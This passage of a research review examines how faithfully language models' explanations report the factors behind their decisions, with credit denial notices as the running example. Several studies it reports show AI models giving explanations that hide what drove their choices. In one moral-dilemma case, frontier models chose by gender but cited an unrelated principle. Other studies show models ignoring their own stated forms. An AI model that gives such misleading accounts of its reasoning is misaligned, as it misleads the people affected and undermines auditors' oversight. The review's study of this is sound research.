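The NSG is the share of the possible improvement in prediction accuracy that the explanations deliver. For GPT-5.2, accuracy rose from 72.5% to 82.05%, which is 9.55 of a possible 27.5 points, so the NSG was about 35%. An NSG of 0 means the explanations didn't help, and a negative one means they made predictions worse.

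The researchers tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets, covering subjects such as heart disease, income and staff turnover. In six of the datasets, each pair consisted of real records that differed in at most two features. Five predictors made the guesses. All 18 models had a positive NSG, from 11% for the smallest to 37% for the best, with an average of about 29%. Accuracy rose by about eight percentage points on average. This is good evidence that models' explanations contain information about their decisions.

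However, explanations can help on average while hiding a decisive factor. For example, out of 100 pairs of loan applications, 90 might differ in income or debt and 10 only in the applicant's age. The model's explanations might describe its use of income and debt well but wrongly rule out age, which always matters.

| Difference between the applications | Pairs | Correct guesses without explanation | Correct guesses with explanation |
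|---|---|---|---|
| Income or debt | 90 | 65 | 80 |
| Age | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 70 | 80 |

The NSG is (0.80 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70), or 33%, which is about what the best real models achieve. Yet the explanations misled the predictor whenever a pair differed only in age. The score would be higher if fewer pairs differed in age, even if the model treated older applicants exactly the same way.

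Mayne and colleagues presented GPT-5.2 with a car that would kill four men if it kept going and four women if it swerved. The model chose to keep going and explained that it was following the principle of "not taking active measures". When the researchers swapped the genders, the model chose to swerve, so the men died in both versions. The explanation never mentioned gender. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly.

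After reading the explanation, all five predictors guessed wrong in about 7% of cases for frontier models and roughly 13% to 15% for the smallest models. Some of these cases may have been hard to predict, since the count includes any that the predictors would have got wrong without the explanation. But at the 7% rate, a lender that sends 100,000 denials a year could still mislead several thousand people.

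The NSG also varied widely between subjects. It was 43% for diabetes cases but only 6% for moral dilemmas like the one with the car. On those dilemmas, the explanations from one mid-sized model, Gemma 3 12B, had an NSG of −30%, so predictors would have done better without them.

### Do models know something that outsiders don't?

An explanation might help a predictor without revealing anything about the model's decision. Any sensible account of who gets heart disease could help, just as the outsiders in Nisbett and Bellows's study could guess what influenced people's ratings without having seen the file. Almost any explanation might also make predictors less likely to expect a change in the model's answer when there was none. In cases where the answer stayed the same, they wrongly predicted a change 17% to 39% of the time without an explanation and 12% to 20% of the time with one.

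Mayne and colleagues therefore replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. (Google's Gemma 3 and Gemini 3 counted as separate families.) The models' own explanations were slightly more helpful. Their average NSG ranged from 30% to 36% across families, compared with 28% to 33% for the replacements. The advantage ranged from 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points and was statistically significant in every family.

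Models' explanations therefore seem to contain information about their decisions that an outsider can't infer from the case and the answer. Mayne and colleagues point out that this information might come from the models' access to their own reasoning, or only from what they learned about their own habits during training. But outsiders' explanations provided about nine tenths of the benefit, so most of the explanations' usefulness could come from general theories about the subject, as Nisbett and Wilson thought was true of people.

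People may benefit less than the predictors did. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 volunteers to predict how GPT-4 would answer variations on a general knowledge question. With the model's explanation, their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, but their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Some volunteers abandoned a correct guess because of a persuasive detail that turned out not to matter. The study was small and the model is old, but such a rise in confidence with so little gain in accuracy is worrying for anyone who relies on a notice to decide what to do next.

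### Explanations for different groups

Turpin and Matton found that explanations can conceal the influence of gender or wealth. Mayne and colleagues looked for a similar pattern by checking which differences between cases made an explanation more likely to mislead all the predictors. When the models estimated people's incomes, differences in education and occupation raised this risk, while differences in race, sex and age had almost no effect. They concluded that the models mostly had trouble describing how they used relevant facts and weren't hiding social bias in particular. This is reassuring about the typical case, though the car example shows that there are exceptions.

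In *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models*, Veldanda (2026) studied whether some people receive less faithful explanations than others, using 80 scenarios about hiring, medical triage, credit and legal judgments. Each scenario had two versions that differed mainly in a name or description suggesting the person's gender, race, age or religion. The prompt announced a decision, and five models had to explain it.

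Veldanda couldn't measure faithfulness directly, so as a proxy, the same model also had to justify the opposite decision, and software measured how much the two explanations differed in meaning. An explanation that would fit an approval and a denial equally well probably gives little information about either decision. The proxy differed by 0.126 on average between the two people in a pair, on a scale where 0 means a model's explanations for opposite decisions are identical in meaning.

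This is weak evidence of unequal faithfulness. The models were explaining decisions they had not made, so no factor in the file had driven those decisions. The main analysis also didn't account for which person had the higher score, so any random variation counts as a disparity, and two names from the same group might have differed by just as much. Veldanda describes the proxy results as exploratory.

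The results that take direction into account are more informative, but they concern style and length. Explanations for women were 17 words longer on average than those for men. Muslim applicants received about 1.5 fewer distinct reasons than Christian applicants, though only eight scenarios compared religions. No directional difference between white applicants and those from racial minorities was statistically significant. Fewer reasons could mean more omissions, but only an intervention test on the models' own decisions could show that.

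Veldanda also told two of the models either to ignore personal characteristics or to explain decisions equally thoroughly for everyone. Each instruction reduced the gap in the proxy by at least 78%. The proxy can't show whether the explanations became more consistent or all became equally vague.

### Reasons before and after the answer

Some of these studies examined chains of thought and others post-hoc explanations. A chain of thought comes before the answer but doesn't always influence it. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) tests for this influence by cutting off the reasoning after each sentence and asking the model for an answer. If the answer stops changing after the second of ten sentences, the other eight probably didn't affect it. They might still describe the model's reasons accurately, just as a letter explaining a loan decision can be accurate even though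 it was written afterward.

Neither chains of thought nor explanations given after the answer are clearly more faithful. In McMillan and colleagues' experiments, post-hoc explanations scored lower than ordinary chains of thought in five of six comparisons, but the intervals overlapped in all of them. Hong and Roth found that the two types helped model predictors about equally, with a slight advantage for post-hoc explanations. Mayne and colleagues found that, for the Qwen 3 models, predictors did better with the explanation in the final response than with the chain of thought. The explanations averaged 135 words and the chains of thought 722, so the important points may have been easier to find in the explanations.

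A chain of thought seems more useful for finding an influence that the model doesn't report to the user. In more than half of the influenced cases in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, the hint appeared only in the chain of thought. A person who receives a denial notice normally wouldn't see it, but an auditor might.

Auditors may not be able to rely on this for long. Mayne and colleagues expect more capable models to do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so written reasoning will help produce the answer less often. An auditor can still change a fact in the applicant's file and compare the decisions, since that test doesn't require written reasoning.

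## Does imposing a format make a language model's explanations less faithful?

Nobody seems to have measured this directly. Doing so would require checking a free-form and a formatted explanation of the same decision against the factors that drove it. The nearest studies compare one format with another, and in the most relevant of them, the same instruction made some models' explanations less faithful and others' more faithful. There is better evidence that formats can make models' answers less accurate, which is a different problem but can sometimes lead to unfaithful explanations.

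### Changing the form of the explanation

In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) varied the steps that models had to follow to explain their answers. Ten open-weight models from the Llama and Qwen families judged whether film reviews were positive or negative, and whether one sentence followed from another. Each model then explained its answer by trying to reverse it with the smallest possible edit to the text. For example, a model that had called a review negative might change "dull" to "engaging". The researchers gave the edited text back to the model as a new case and counted the explanation as faithful if the answer changed.

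The study compared three ways of asking the model for the edit. In the baseline, the researchers told the model how it had classified the text and then asked for the edit. In the second version, the model made the edit in the same conversation as its original answer. In the "rationale-guided" version, the model first had to list the words that had caused its answer, and could then change only those words. This version is the most like a form, because the model has to commit to a set of reasons before it makes the edit.

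The table shows how often the edit reversed the answer for the six largest models, with and without the word list.

| Model | Reviews, baseline | Reviews, word list first | Sentence pairs, baseline | Sentence pairs, word list first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 79.9% | 93.5% | 64.8% | 64.3% |
| Llama 70B | 82.4% | 89.4% | 87.2% | 87.3% |
| Qwen 7B | 64.8% | 80.9% | 80.0% | 85.4% |
| Qwen 14B | 80.9% | 73.9% | 84.4% | 83.8% |
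| Qwen 32B | 92.0% | 82.4% | 94.7% | 90.3% |
| Qwen 72B | 94.0% | 82.9% | 93.7% | 92.0% |

Across all ten models and both tasks, the average rate was 62% for the baseline, 63% with the word list and 65% in the same conversation. The word list raised the rate in 11 of the 20 combinations of model and task, but lowered it for the three largest Qwen models on both tasks, by as much as 11 percentage points. Kalyvas and colleagues conclude in their results that the word list lowers faithfulness. Their scores support only the more cautious statement in their abstract, that the word list doesn't consistently improve faithfulness.

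The word list did make the explanations look more plausible. Human annotators had marked the words that justified each answer, and in 15 of the 20 combinations the edits matched those words best when the model had listed its reasons first. For Qwen 32B on film reviews, the share of edits that fell on the marked words rose from 43% to 60%, but the share of edits that reversed the answer fell from 92% to 82%, so anyone judging by plausibility would have preferred the less faithful explanations.

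Kalyvas and colleagues suspect that the edits reflected the structure of the prompt rather than the basis of the decision. Another possible explanation is the size of the edits. The word list made them smaller, and a smaller edit is less likely to reverse an answer even if it changes the right words. Qwen 32B's edits altered about 10% of each review with the list, compared with 26% without it. But Llama 8B's edits shrank by a similar amount and reversed its answers more often, so size can't be the whole explanation.

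Model size mattered far more than how the model was asked. Averaged over the three versions, the smallest Llama model reversed its answer on 4% of the film reviews and the largest on 89%. If credit decisions resemble these tasks, a lender that replaced a large model with a small one to save money could lose much more faithfulness than it would by changing the form.

### No form is best for every model

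*Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (Madsen, Chandar and Reddy, 2024) had earlier compared three forms of explanation on models that are now old. The first was an edit that reverses the model's answer. For instance, Llama 2 rejected a biology graduate for a senior software job. When asked to reverse this by changing at most five words of the résumé, it replaced the biology degree with one in computer science, and in a fresh conversation it accepted the edited résumé. The other two forms were a list of the important words and a copy of the text with those words blacked out. These counted as faithful if the model could no longer classify the text without those words.

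On film reviews, the most faithful form of explanation was edits for Llama 2, word lists for Mistral, and blacked-out text for Falcon 40B. Faithfulness also varied by task. The largest Llama 2 model's edits were consistently faithful only on film reviews, and its word lists were faithful on only two of the other three tasks.

A word list and a blacked-out text express the same claim in different layouts, and the largest Llama 2 model had nearly identical results with both. This suggests that layout alone may matter less than what the model has to claim. Edits are harder to compare with these two formats because they were tested differently. Turning a positive review into a negative one may be easier than removing every sign of its author's opinion.

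Madsen and colleagues saw no reason to trust free-form explanations more, since their tests couldn't check them. This is probably why free-form baselines are so rare. Researchers often impose a format so that they can measure faithfulness. *Lost in Interpretation* (2026), for example, required models to copy their evidence word for word into a structured record so that the researchers knew which words to test.

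*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) compares explanations built from templates with reasons that models write themselves. But the models had to write even their step-by-step reasons in strict JSON, a data format that software can read. The explanations also differed in length. For one Llama model, explanations from a template that listed words averaged 10 words, while the model's step-by-step reasons averaged 31. If readers predicted the model's behavior better from one type of explanation, the reason might be the difference in detail rather than the format.

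### A limit of one word

The best evidence on limits comes from Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*. They asked two models to explain their answers by naming, blacking out or replacing a single word. To find out which word mattered most, they hid each word w of the text x in turn and measured how far the probability of the model's answer fell:

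influence of w = P(answer | x) − P(answer | x without w).

When the smaller model judged whether social media posts were positive or negative, hiding the word it had named changed its answer in only 12% of cases. Hiding the word with the greatest measured influence changed it in 34%, so the model often named the wrong word. But in about two thirds of cases, probably no single word would have changed the answer, so even a perfect explainer would have failed if limited to one word. The public housing case has the same problem, since changing either fact alone would not reverse the denial.

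Without the limit, the score for listed words rose from 12% to 22% for the smaller model and from 14% to 23% for the larger one. Hiding more words makes a change of answer more likely whichever words are hidden, so this rise doesn't show that the models became better at identifying what mattered. The smaller model's score for blacked-out explanations fell from 10% to 7% without the limit.

Doi and colleagues then trained the models on 50,000 explanations built from the most influential words. On the social media posts, the larger model's scores rose from 14% to 26% for naming a word, from 11% to 20% for blacking one out and from 30% to 60% for replacing one. Training in one format often improved the others too, so that a model trained only to name words, for example, got better at replacing them. Some of the unfaithfulness in each format therefore seems to come from a general weakness at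 identifying influential words, which a different format wouldn't fix. But all three formats were rigid, so it isn't known whether the improvement would carry over to an explanation written as an ordinary letter.

### The choice of test

A format effect might also appear on one faithfulness test but not on another. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues, 2026) studied whether including explanations as examples in a prompt improves a model's answers. It also scored models' own explanations with two faithfulness tests. One averaged three checks, such as whether the model detected that key information was missing. The other rewrote the explanation to support a different answer and checked whether the model then gave that answer. The paper didn't compare the faithfulness of different types of explanation.

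The two tests gave different results for roughly half the explanations. Some of this was inevitable, because the researchers labeled only the top quarter of scores on the first test as faithful, regardless of how many explanations passed the second. If the second test passed half of them, two unrelated tests would also disagree half the time. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* warns against assuming that one test works for every form of explanation. A researcher who scored letters with one test and checklists with another could therefore mistake a difference between the tests for an effect of the format.

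### Does the decision follow the form?

The explanations discussed so far came after the answers. Many companies instead have a model fill in a checklist first and then decide based on the entries, so that staff can inspect and correct them. *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the decision depends on the checklist.

One of their four tasks was grading chemistry answers. The model marked six to eight statements about a student's answer as true or false, each worth a set number of points, and then gave a total grade. Suppose it marks two statements worth 3 points each as true and gives a grade of 6. The researchers then change one of those marks to false, leave the student's answer unchanged, and ask for the grade again. The statements marked true now add up to 3 points. If the model still gives 6, its grade didn't come from the marked statements.

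The other tasks worked similarly. For fact-checking, the form held yes-or-no answers to smaller questions. For statements about tables, it held a database query. For computer code, it held a record of each variable's value as the program ran. In every task, a fixed rule determined which answer the form implied. The table averages results across 12 open-weight models.

| Task | Answer matches the original form | Answer matches the edited form | Both match |
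|---|---|---|---|
| Grading | 63% | 58% | 46% |
| Fact-checking | 70% | 55% | 46% |
| Statements about tables | 29% | 48% | 22% |
| Computer code | 46% | 30% | 23% |

Somov and colleagues emphasize the drop of up to 24 points from the first column to the last. Some drop would occur even if the models made mistakes at random, because matching twice is harder than matching once. The middle column is a fairer guide, and it shows a modest decline for grading, larger declines for fact-checking and code, and an increase for statements about tables.

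The problem is clearest in the largest model, Qwen3-235B. On the code task, its answer matched its original form 74% of the time but the edited form only 17%. It could apparently work out the result from the program, so the form was accurate but largely unnecessary. A loan officer who read the original forms would have no reason to suspect this, because the entries usually agreed with the decision.

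Models also usually followed edits that introduced an error more readily than edits that corrected one. This is unfortunate for human oversight, since reviewers normally change an entry to correct it. Telling the models to trust the form over everything else had inconsistent effects. After one model was trained to follow edited forms, the share of cases in which both answers matched rose from 52% to 73% for grading but stayed at about 30% for fact-checking.

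The researchers also had eight of the models pass their forms to a program that calculated the answer, so a model only had to copy its entries correctly. In most cases this cut the gap between the first and last columns to less than 3 points. Some models had evidently struggled with the calculation, while others had ignored the form and solved the problem directly.

For a lender, therefore, consistency between a form and a decision is weak evidence that the form explains the decision. If a model enters "income too low" and then denies the loan, someone should change that entry to see whether the decision changes. If a fixed rule made the decision from the entries, the decision would be certain to depend on them. But the applicant's age could still affect the decision by influencing whether the model enters "income too low."

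A model may sometimes be right to ignore an edited form, since a sensible grader might trust the student's answer over a form that contradicts it. The study also didn't compare the form with free-form reasoning. A model might ignore edits to an ordinary paragraph of reasoning just as often, so these results don't show that the form made the model's explanations less faithful.

### Formats and accuracy

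Researchers have studied how formats affect the accuracy of models' answers far more than how they affect the faithfulness of explanations. According to *Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026), Tam and colleagues found in 2024 that instructing models to answer in formats such as JSON significantly worsened their reasoning, and that stricter rules worsened it more. But Fan also discusses a 2026 analysis by Yuan and colleagues that found no causal effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios.

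Fan's own experiment used 100 difficult math problems. One prompt briefly asked the model to think step by step. Another asked in detail for the known values, the approach and each step with a check, in ordinary prose. A third asked for the same details in fixed JSON fields. Comparing the last two prompts helps separate the effect of the format from the effect of asking for more detail.

| Model | Brief request | Detailed request in prose | Same details in JSON |
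|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% |

Haiku lost accuracy mostly because 49% of its JSON answers hit the length limit. Quadrupling the limit raised its accuracy to 84%. GPT-4o-mini never hit the limit and gained only about 2 points from a higher one. Fan thinks that producing valid JSON competes with reasoning for the model's capacity, and that stronger models have enough capacity for both.

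There is some evidence against the second part. When Fan later reran Sonnet with the longest JSON format, it scored 60% and 63%, compared with 93% in the original run. Fan attributes the drop to changes on the provider's servers. That is possible, but it would mean a lender couldn't rely on the original result either.

Letting the models reason freely and convert the result to JSON afterward restored most of the lost accuracy. Haiku scored 82% this way and GPT-4o-mini 57%, both fairly close to their scores without JSON. Fan also examined 81 problems that three models solved in free form but got wrong in JSON. In 30 of them, the model had skipped part of the reasoning, apparently to fill in the fields sooner.

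Software can request a format or enforce it. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and enforcement blocks every token that would break the format's rules. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, measured requests and enforcement separately on 200 grade-school math problems.

| Model | No format | JSON requested | JSON enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 90.9% | 95.1% | 93.9% |
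| gpt-oss-20b | 73.8% | 79.5% | 75.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.9% | 80.5% | 55.2% |

Asking for JSON helped two of the models slightly. Enforcing it lowered Llama's score by another 25 points but barely affected Qwen's. The length limit also distorted Verma's first run. Qwen scored only 27% without a format because the limit cut off its long reasoning before it reached an answer. Verma noticed that this score was implausibly low for Qwen and repeated the test.

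*The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) gives an example of output that fits the required format but contains wrong information. A small Qwen model, with 1.5 billion parameters, turned 200 written requests into calendar entries. Every entry fit the format, whether the software requested it or enforced it. But 91.5% of the entries were correct when the software only requested the format, compared with 48% when it enforced it. Nearly all the errors under enforcement were wrong durations. When someone asked for a 30-minute meeting with Leo, the model got the date, time and topic right but booked 180 minutes. No automatic check of the format would have caught this, because 180 is a valid number of minutes.

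Ray tested only small models, and enforcing the format made one of them more accurate on a set of reasoning problems because its JSON was often malformed without enforcement. Still, the result is a warning to companies that check only whether every field contains the right kind of entry. In a denial notice, for example, "income insufficient" would pass that check for any applicant.

### When lost accuracy becomes lost faithfulness

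None of these accuracy studies measured faithfulness, and an explanation can be faithful whether or not the decision is right. A drop in accuracy from 89% to 53% therefore doesn't by itself show how many explanations became unfaithful.

A format that worsens a model's decisions could also make its explanations less faithful if the model has to decide and explain in a single response. Suppose a long form makes a model skip its analysis of an applicant's debts and fall back on a crude rule about age. The model may still enter something about debt in the field for the main reason, because that is what such forms usually contain. But a format could also make a decision cruder and easier to explain, for example by leading the model to consider only income and say so.

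The kind of explanation a model must give can change its choice. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) asked models to choose between risky options with no explanation, a one-sentence explanation or a full mathematical one. The choices differed across these conditions, and requiring a mathematical explanation often made them less rational than requiring a single sentence.

Enforcement can also distort the reason itself while leaving the decision alone. Suppose the length of a loan led to a denial, and that in free form the model would name loan length 70% of the time, income 20% and credit history 10%. The lender's list contains only income and credit history, and the software blocks everything else. If the model's remaining preferences keep their proportions, it will cite income in

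0.20 / (0.20 + 0.10) = 67%

of notices and credit history in the other 33%. A model that usually gave the right reason now never does.

Real software blocks tokens one at a time, which could produce odder results. A model about to write "Length of loan" might get as far as "Length of" before the software blocked "loan". If the list includes "Length of employment", that may be the only way the model can finish the phrase. The notice would then cite employment because the two phrases start with the same words.

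Having the model reason first and fill in the form afterward keeps the format from affecting its decision. This works well when the form has a field for everything the model needs to record, as Ray's calendar form did. But if the form has no entry for loan length, a model that faithfully gave loan length as its reason in free-form text still has to record something else on the form.

There is also indirect evidence that models might invent reasons to fill compulsory fields on a notice. Verma tested whether models would refrain from using a software tool when no available tool suited the request. Mistral-7B refrained only 46% of the time, and otherwise filled in a call to an irrelevant tool. However, Verma did not ask it to explain a decision.

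### Choosing from a closed list

A short search turned up no experiment in which a language model had to choose its reasons from a closed list and researchers checked those choices against the factors known to have driven its decision. One may exist, but the format most like a credit checklist has no known direct test.

Requiring a language model to pick from a fixed list of reasons can make its explanations less faithful, because it can't choose a reason that the list leaves out. How often this happens depends on the lender's model and the lender's list, and someone could estimate it by comparing the two, without querying the language model.

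The effect is less clear when the right reason is on the list. The nearest thing to a test is the experiment by Kalyvas and colleagues, where word lists changed the rate at which edits reversed answers by −12 to +17 percentage points. But the models wrote those lists themselves from the text they were given, so the right word was always available. A model that uses a lender's list has to match its reasons to someone else's categories, and might choose a familiar entry such as income over a correct but unusual one.

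An "Other" option would help with missing reasons only if the model used it, and people in the survey experiments rarely did. A model's behavior may also depend on whether the lender's software asks it to choose from the list or forces it to. If the software only asks, the model can still write an unlisted reason such as "loan too long". An employee might then have to correct the notice by hand, but would see the real reason.

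## Can a format make stated reasons more faithful?

A format can improve faithfulness by prompting the explainer to mention a factor that a free-form explanation would leave out. It can do more if the decision depends only on the factors on the form, because the reasons then come directly from the calculation. The best evidence for this kind of prompting comes from language models that explained denials under written rules. When the instructions asked for every rule behind the denial, explanations from 14 models became much more useful to the person denied, though most of the smaller models also cited more irrelevant facts.

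### What a list can add

A form with a line for each factor prompts a loan officer to address the applicant's bank balance, which the officer might forget or think too obvious to mention in a letter. Standard categories also let an auditor count how often a lender cites each reason and compare this with how often the factor mattered in intervention tests. With letters, someone first has to decide whether "low balance" and "limited cushion" are the same reason.

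Language models have some ability to fill in such forms accurately. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) had models choose between two drugs, policies or software products, each rated low, medium or high on four attributes such as safety, and name the attribute that mattered most. They then fitted a regression to each model's choices in other cases, which predicted 80% of its new choices. The attribute a model named was the most influential one in the regression 61% of the time. This rate ranged from 37% when GPT-5-nano chose software to 85% when GPT-5-mini used more reasoning to choose policies.

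This experiment comes close to directly testing a closed list, but the list always included every attribute the model saw, so a reason could never be missing. The researchers also swapped in an irrelevant attribute, such as the thickness of a label's border, and the models named it in at most 0.3% of answers. That result is encouraging about unsound citation, but a model might avoid border thickness only because it is an implausible reason.

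A form could instead require a number for every factor, so that none can be left out. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained two GPT-4o models to choose on behalf of 100 imaginary people, each with random preferences about five attributes of a product. The weights the models reported correlated at about 0.5 with the weights they used, and at about 0.75 after training on examples of correct reports. The original models, without the trained preferences, reported weights that had almost no correlation with the ones the trained models used, so common sense can't explain the result. Both studies show that models can use these formats fairly well, but neither included free-form explanations for comparison, so they don't show that the formats helped.

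### Decisions computed from the form

Suppose a lender scores the 48-month loan application on four factors and requires 60 points for approval.

| Factor | Points available | Points earned | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of loan | 25 | 5 | 20 |
| Checking account balance | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Employment | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| Credit history | 25 | 25 | 0 |

The applicant earns 55 points, and the lender denies the loan. In the notice, the lender can list the factors in order of points lost. Nothing outside the table can have affected the total, so the lender doesn't have to guess what drove the decision. It still has to choose a reference (here, a perfect score) and a cut-off, as it does with Shapley values.

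A list of scores is much less informative if the model makes the overall decision separately. Companies use language models to grade text on several criteria and then give an overall verdict. According to *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026), the criterion scores explained only 10% of the variation in one model's verdicts and 74% in another's. Some of the unexplained variation may be random, but the scores would still give a reader a poor idea of why the first model reached its verdicts.

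Software could add up the scores instead, so that they fully determine the verdict. But the scores might still reflect an overall impression. A teacher who likes an essay may mark its grammar too generously, and *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) looks for the same "halo" effect in models that grade essays. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) has models judge one criterion at a time to limit this effect. A lender could also show the model only the employment records when it rates employment, so that the applicant's age can't influence the rating unless the records reveal it.

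### Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model is a neural network that works through a form of its own. The first stage estimates whether certain human-readable concepts apply to a case, and the second stage makes the decision from those estimates:

case → concepts → decision.

Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, used a concept bottleneck model to tell apart two species of sparrow from six concepts, such as a white throat. If the first stage misses a bird's striped chest, a user can correct that entry, and the second stage recalculates the answer.

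They tested the bird model and a similar one for fraudulent emails on 705 people. People classified 76% of the emails correctly without help, 81% when they saw the model's answer and 83% when they also saw its concepts. The last two figures don't differ significantly. But on emails that the model got wrong, people who saw the concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the answer. Across both tasks, concepts helped only under certain conditions. Among other things, people had to find the task difficult and the concepts easy to identify.

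The known weakness of these models is leakage, in which the concept estimates carry extra information. For example, a loan model might give a 90% probability of "unstable income" to a 60-year-old and 80% to a 30-year-old with identical pay records. A notice would list unstable income for both, but the second stage could use the difference to treat the older applicant worse. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, define this kind of leakage using mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. A concept leaks if

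I(estimated concept; decision) > I(true concept; decision).

They give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as how aggressive the tumor looks. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which isn't one of the concepts. The model may learn to encode information about spread in its estimate of aggressiveness. A doctor who corrected that estimate would also change that information, and the new recommendation might make no sense.

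Rounding each estimate to yes or no removes most of its room to carry extra information. Parisini and colleagues say that leakage is impossible by definition if the designers also train the two stages separately. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) finds that yes-or-no concepts can still leak, though less. The two claims may be compatible, because a first stage trained together with the second could learn to flip a borderline answer whenever that helps the decision. Even with separate training, the first stage could use an applicant's age to guess whether their income is unstable.

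A model can make accurate decisions even if its concepts don't mean what their names suggest. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, studied models that add a concept stage to an existing network. They replaced the concepts with random combinations of the network's internal values and still got competitive accuracy, because enough random combinations let the next stage reconstruct the original information. A lender therefore can't validate its list of reasons by showing that the model predicts defaults well.

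*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is useful. Real concept lists are usually incomplete, and a model without the concept "scales" will struggle to recognize reptiles unless it gets that information some other way. With suitable training, a leaky model can stay accurate and still respond properly when a user corrects a concept. This defense is reasonable for identifying animals, but in a credit denial notice, leaked information is a factor missing from the stated reasons, even if it improves the predictions. Some designs even add unlabeled channels beside the concepts, and readers can't tell what information those channels carry. For credit, it seems better to add the missing factor to the list or accept a less accurate model.

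### Why one true reason may not be enough

Software can also compute the exact reasons for a decision made under written rules. Arunkumar V used this to test how well language models explain denials under seven rule systems. Three covered US benefits (food assistance, student aid and public housing), and four covered computer security, such as who may edit a shared document. Twenty models wrote 141,750 explanations. The standard prompt gave the model the request, the rules and the denial, and asked for two to four sentences for a log. The models hadn't made these decisions, so the results measure how well they explain an external system, not how well they report their own reasoning.

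In the public housing case, the model Gemma-4-12B wrote the explanation that cited the family's assets but not its home. That explanation lacked what Arunkumar V calls *recourse validity*. An explanation has recourse validity if some change to the facts it cites would reverse the denial without changing what the person asked for. A student who wants a Pell grant doesn't have recourse if the only remedy is to apply for another kind of aid.

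Let R₁, …, Rₖ be the smallest sets of changeable facts that are each enough to cause the denial of that request, and let T be the changeable facts that the explanation cites. The explanation has recourse validity exactly when

T ∩ Rᵢ ≠ ∅ for every i,

meaning that T includes at least one fact from every set. If T misses a set entirely, the person can change everything in T and those other facts will still cause a denial. For the family, R₁ is {assets} and R₂ is {home}, so an explanation that cites only the assets fails. If the reasons share a fact, a single reason can be enough. This happened in one of the security systems, where every reason involved the user's role. In the other six systems, no single correct reason gave recourse in at least 95% of the possible denials with two or more reasons.

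Such denials were common among the possible cases, accounting for 2,204 of 2,292 in public housing. But that count weights every combination of facts equally, including unlikely ones, so it doesn't show how often real applicants have several reasons against them.

Checking whether the cited reasons were correct barely helped identify the failures. Other language models, asked to judge correctness, gave 84% to 89% of the explanations at least 4 out of 5. When asked whether acting on the explanation would work, the best judge rated a valid explanation above an invalid one 97% of the time. An auditor who looks only for unsound citations would make the same mistake as the models that judged correctness. Noticing the missing home requires counting omissions too.

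### Asking for every reason

Arunkumar V then added a sentence to the prompt asking for every rule behind the denial. The table shows the share of explanations with recourse validity. The small models had 8 to 21 billion parameters, and the frontier models came from Anthropic and OpenAI.

| Independent reasons | Small models, standard prompt | Small models, every rule | Frontier models, standard prompt | Facts that must change |
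|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 96% | 100% | 1.0 |
| 2 | 59% | 90% | 99% | 1.9 |
| 3 | 33% | 71% | 98% | 2.9 |
| 4 or more | 12% | 43% | 84% | 4.5 |

On denials selected to have several reasons, the extra sentence raised recourse validity by 14 to 61 percentage points for 14 of the 15 open-weight models. The other was already at 97%, and the frontier models gained at most 5 points. The small models cited 4.6 facts on average instead of 3.3, but for ten of the 11, a smaller share of those facts was relevant to the denial. The extra sentence therefore reduced omissions but led to more unsound citations.

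A more direct prompt, which asked three models to tell people exactly what to change, barely affected recourse validity. Following the advice as written would have led to approval only 17% to 21% of the time. The three models did best, averaging 95%, when software computed all the reasons from the rules and the models only had to put them into words.

Removing the four-sentence limit also raised recourse validity by 10 to 25 points, whereas addressing the explanation to the applicant made little difference while the limit was in place. The limit applied to sentences, not reasons, but a limit on reasons could do similar harm. In cases with four or more independent reasons, the applicant had to change 4.5 facts on average, so a notice listing four one-fact reasons would often fail to give valid recourse even if all four were true.

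The CFPB's advice that more than four reasons are unlikely to help is easier to defend for credit scores than for eligibility rules. An applicant who falls 5 points short on the scorecard above could pass by improving just one factor. When each rule can bar approval on its own, meeting one doesn't make up for failing another. A limit of four is therefore riskier for benefits, and for lenders that combine a score with fixed rules such as refusing anyone with a bankruptcy. Arunkumar V recommends naming every reason in eligibility decisions, or at least saying that more than one applies. The second option would add only a sentence to the notice and would warn the family before it reapplied.

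Even a complete list of reasons may not show someone how to get what they asked for. In 45% to 86% of the possible benefit denials with several reasons, the request itself and facts the person couldn't change, such as citizenship, were enough for the denial. A full list of reasons for refusing access to a computer system could also help an attacker work out its rules. That concern hardly applies to public housing, where the rules are already public.

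### Changing the decision to match the explanation

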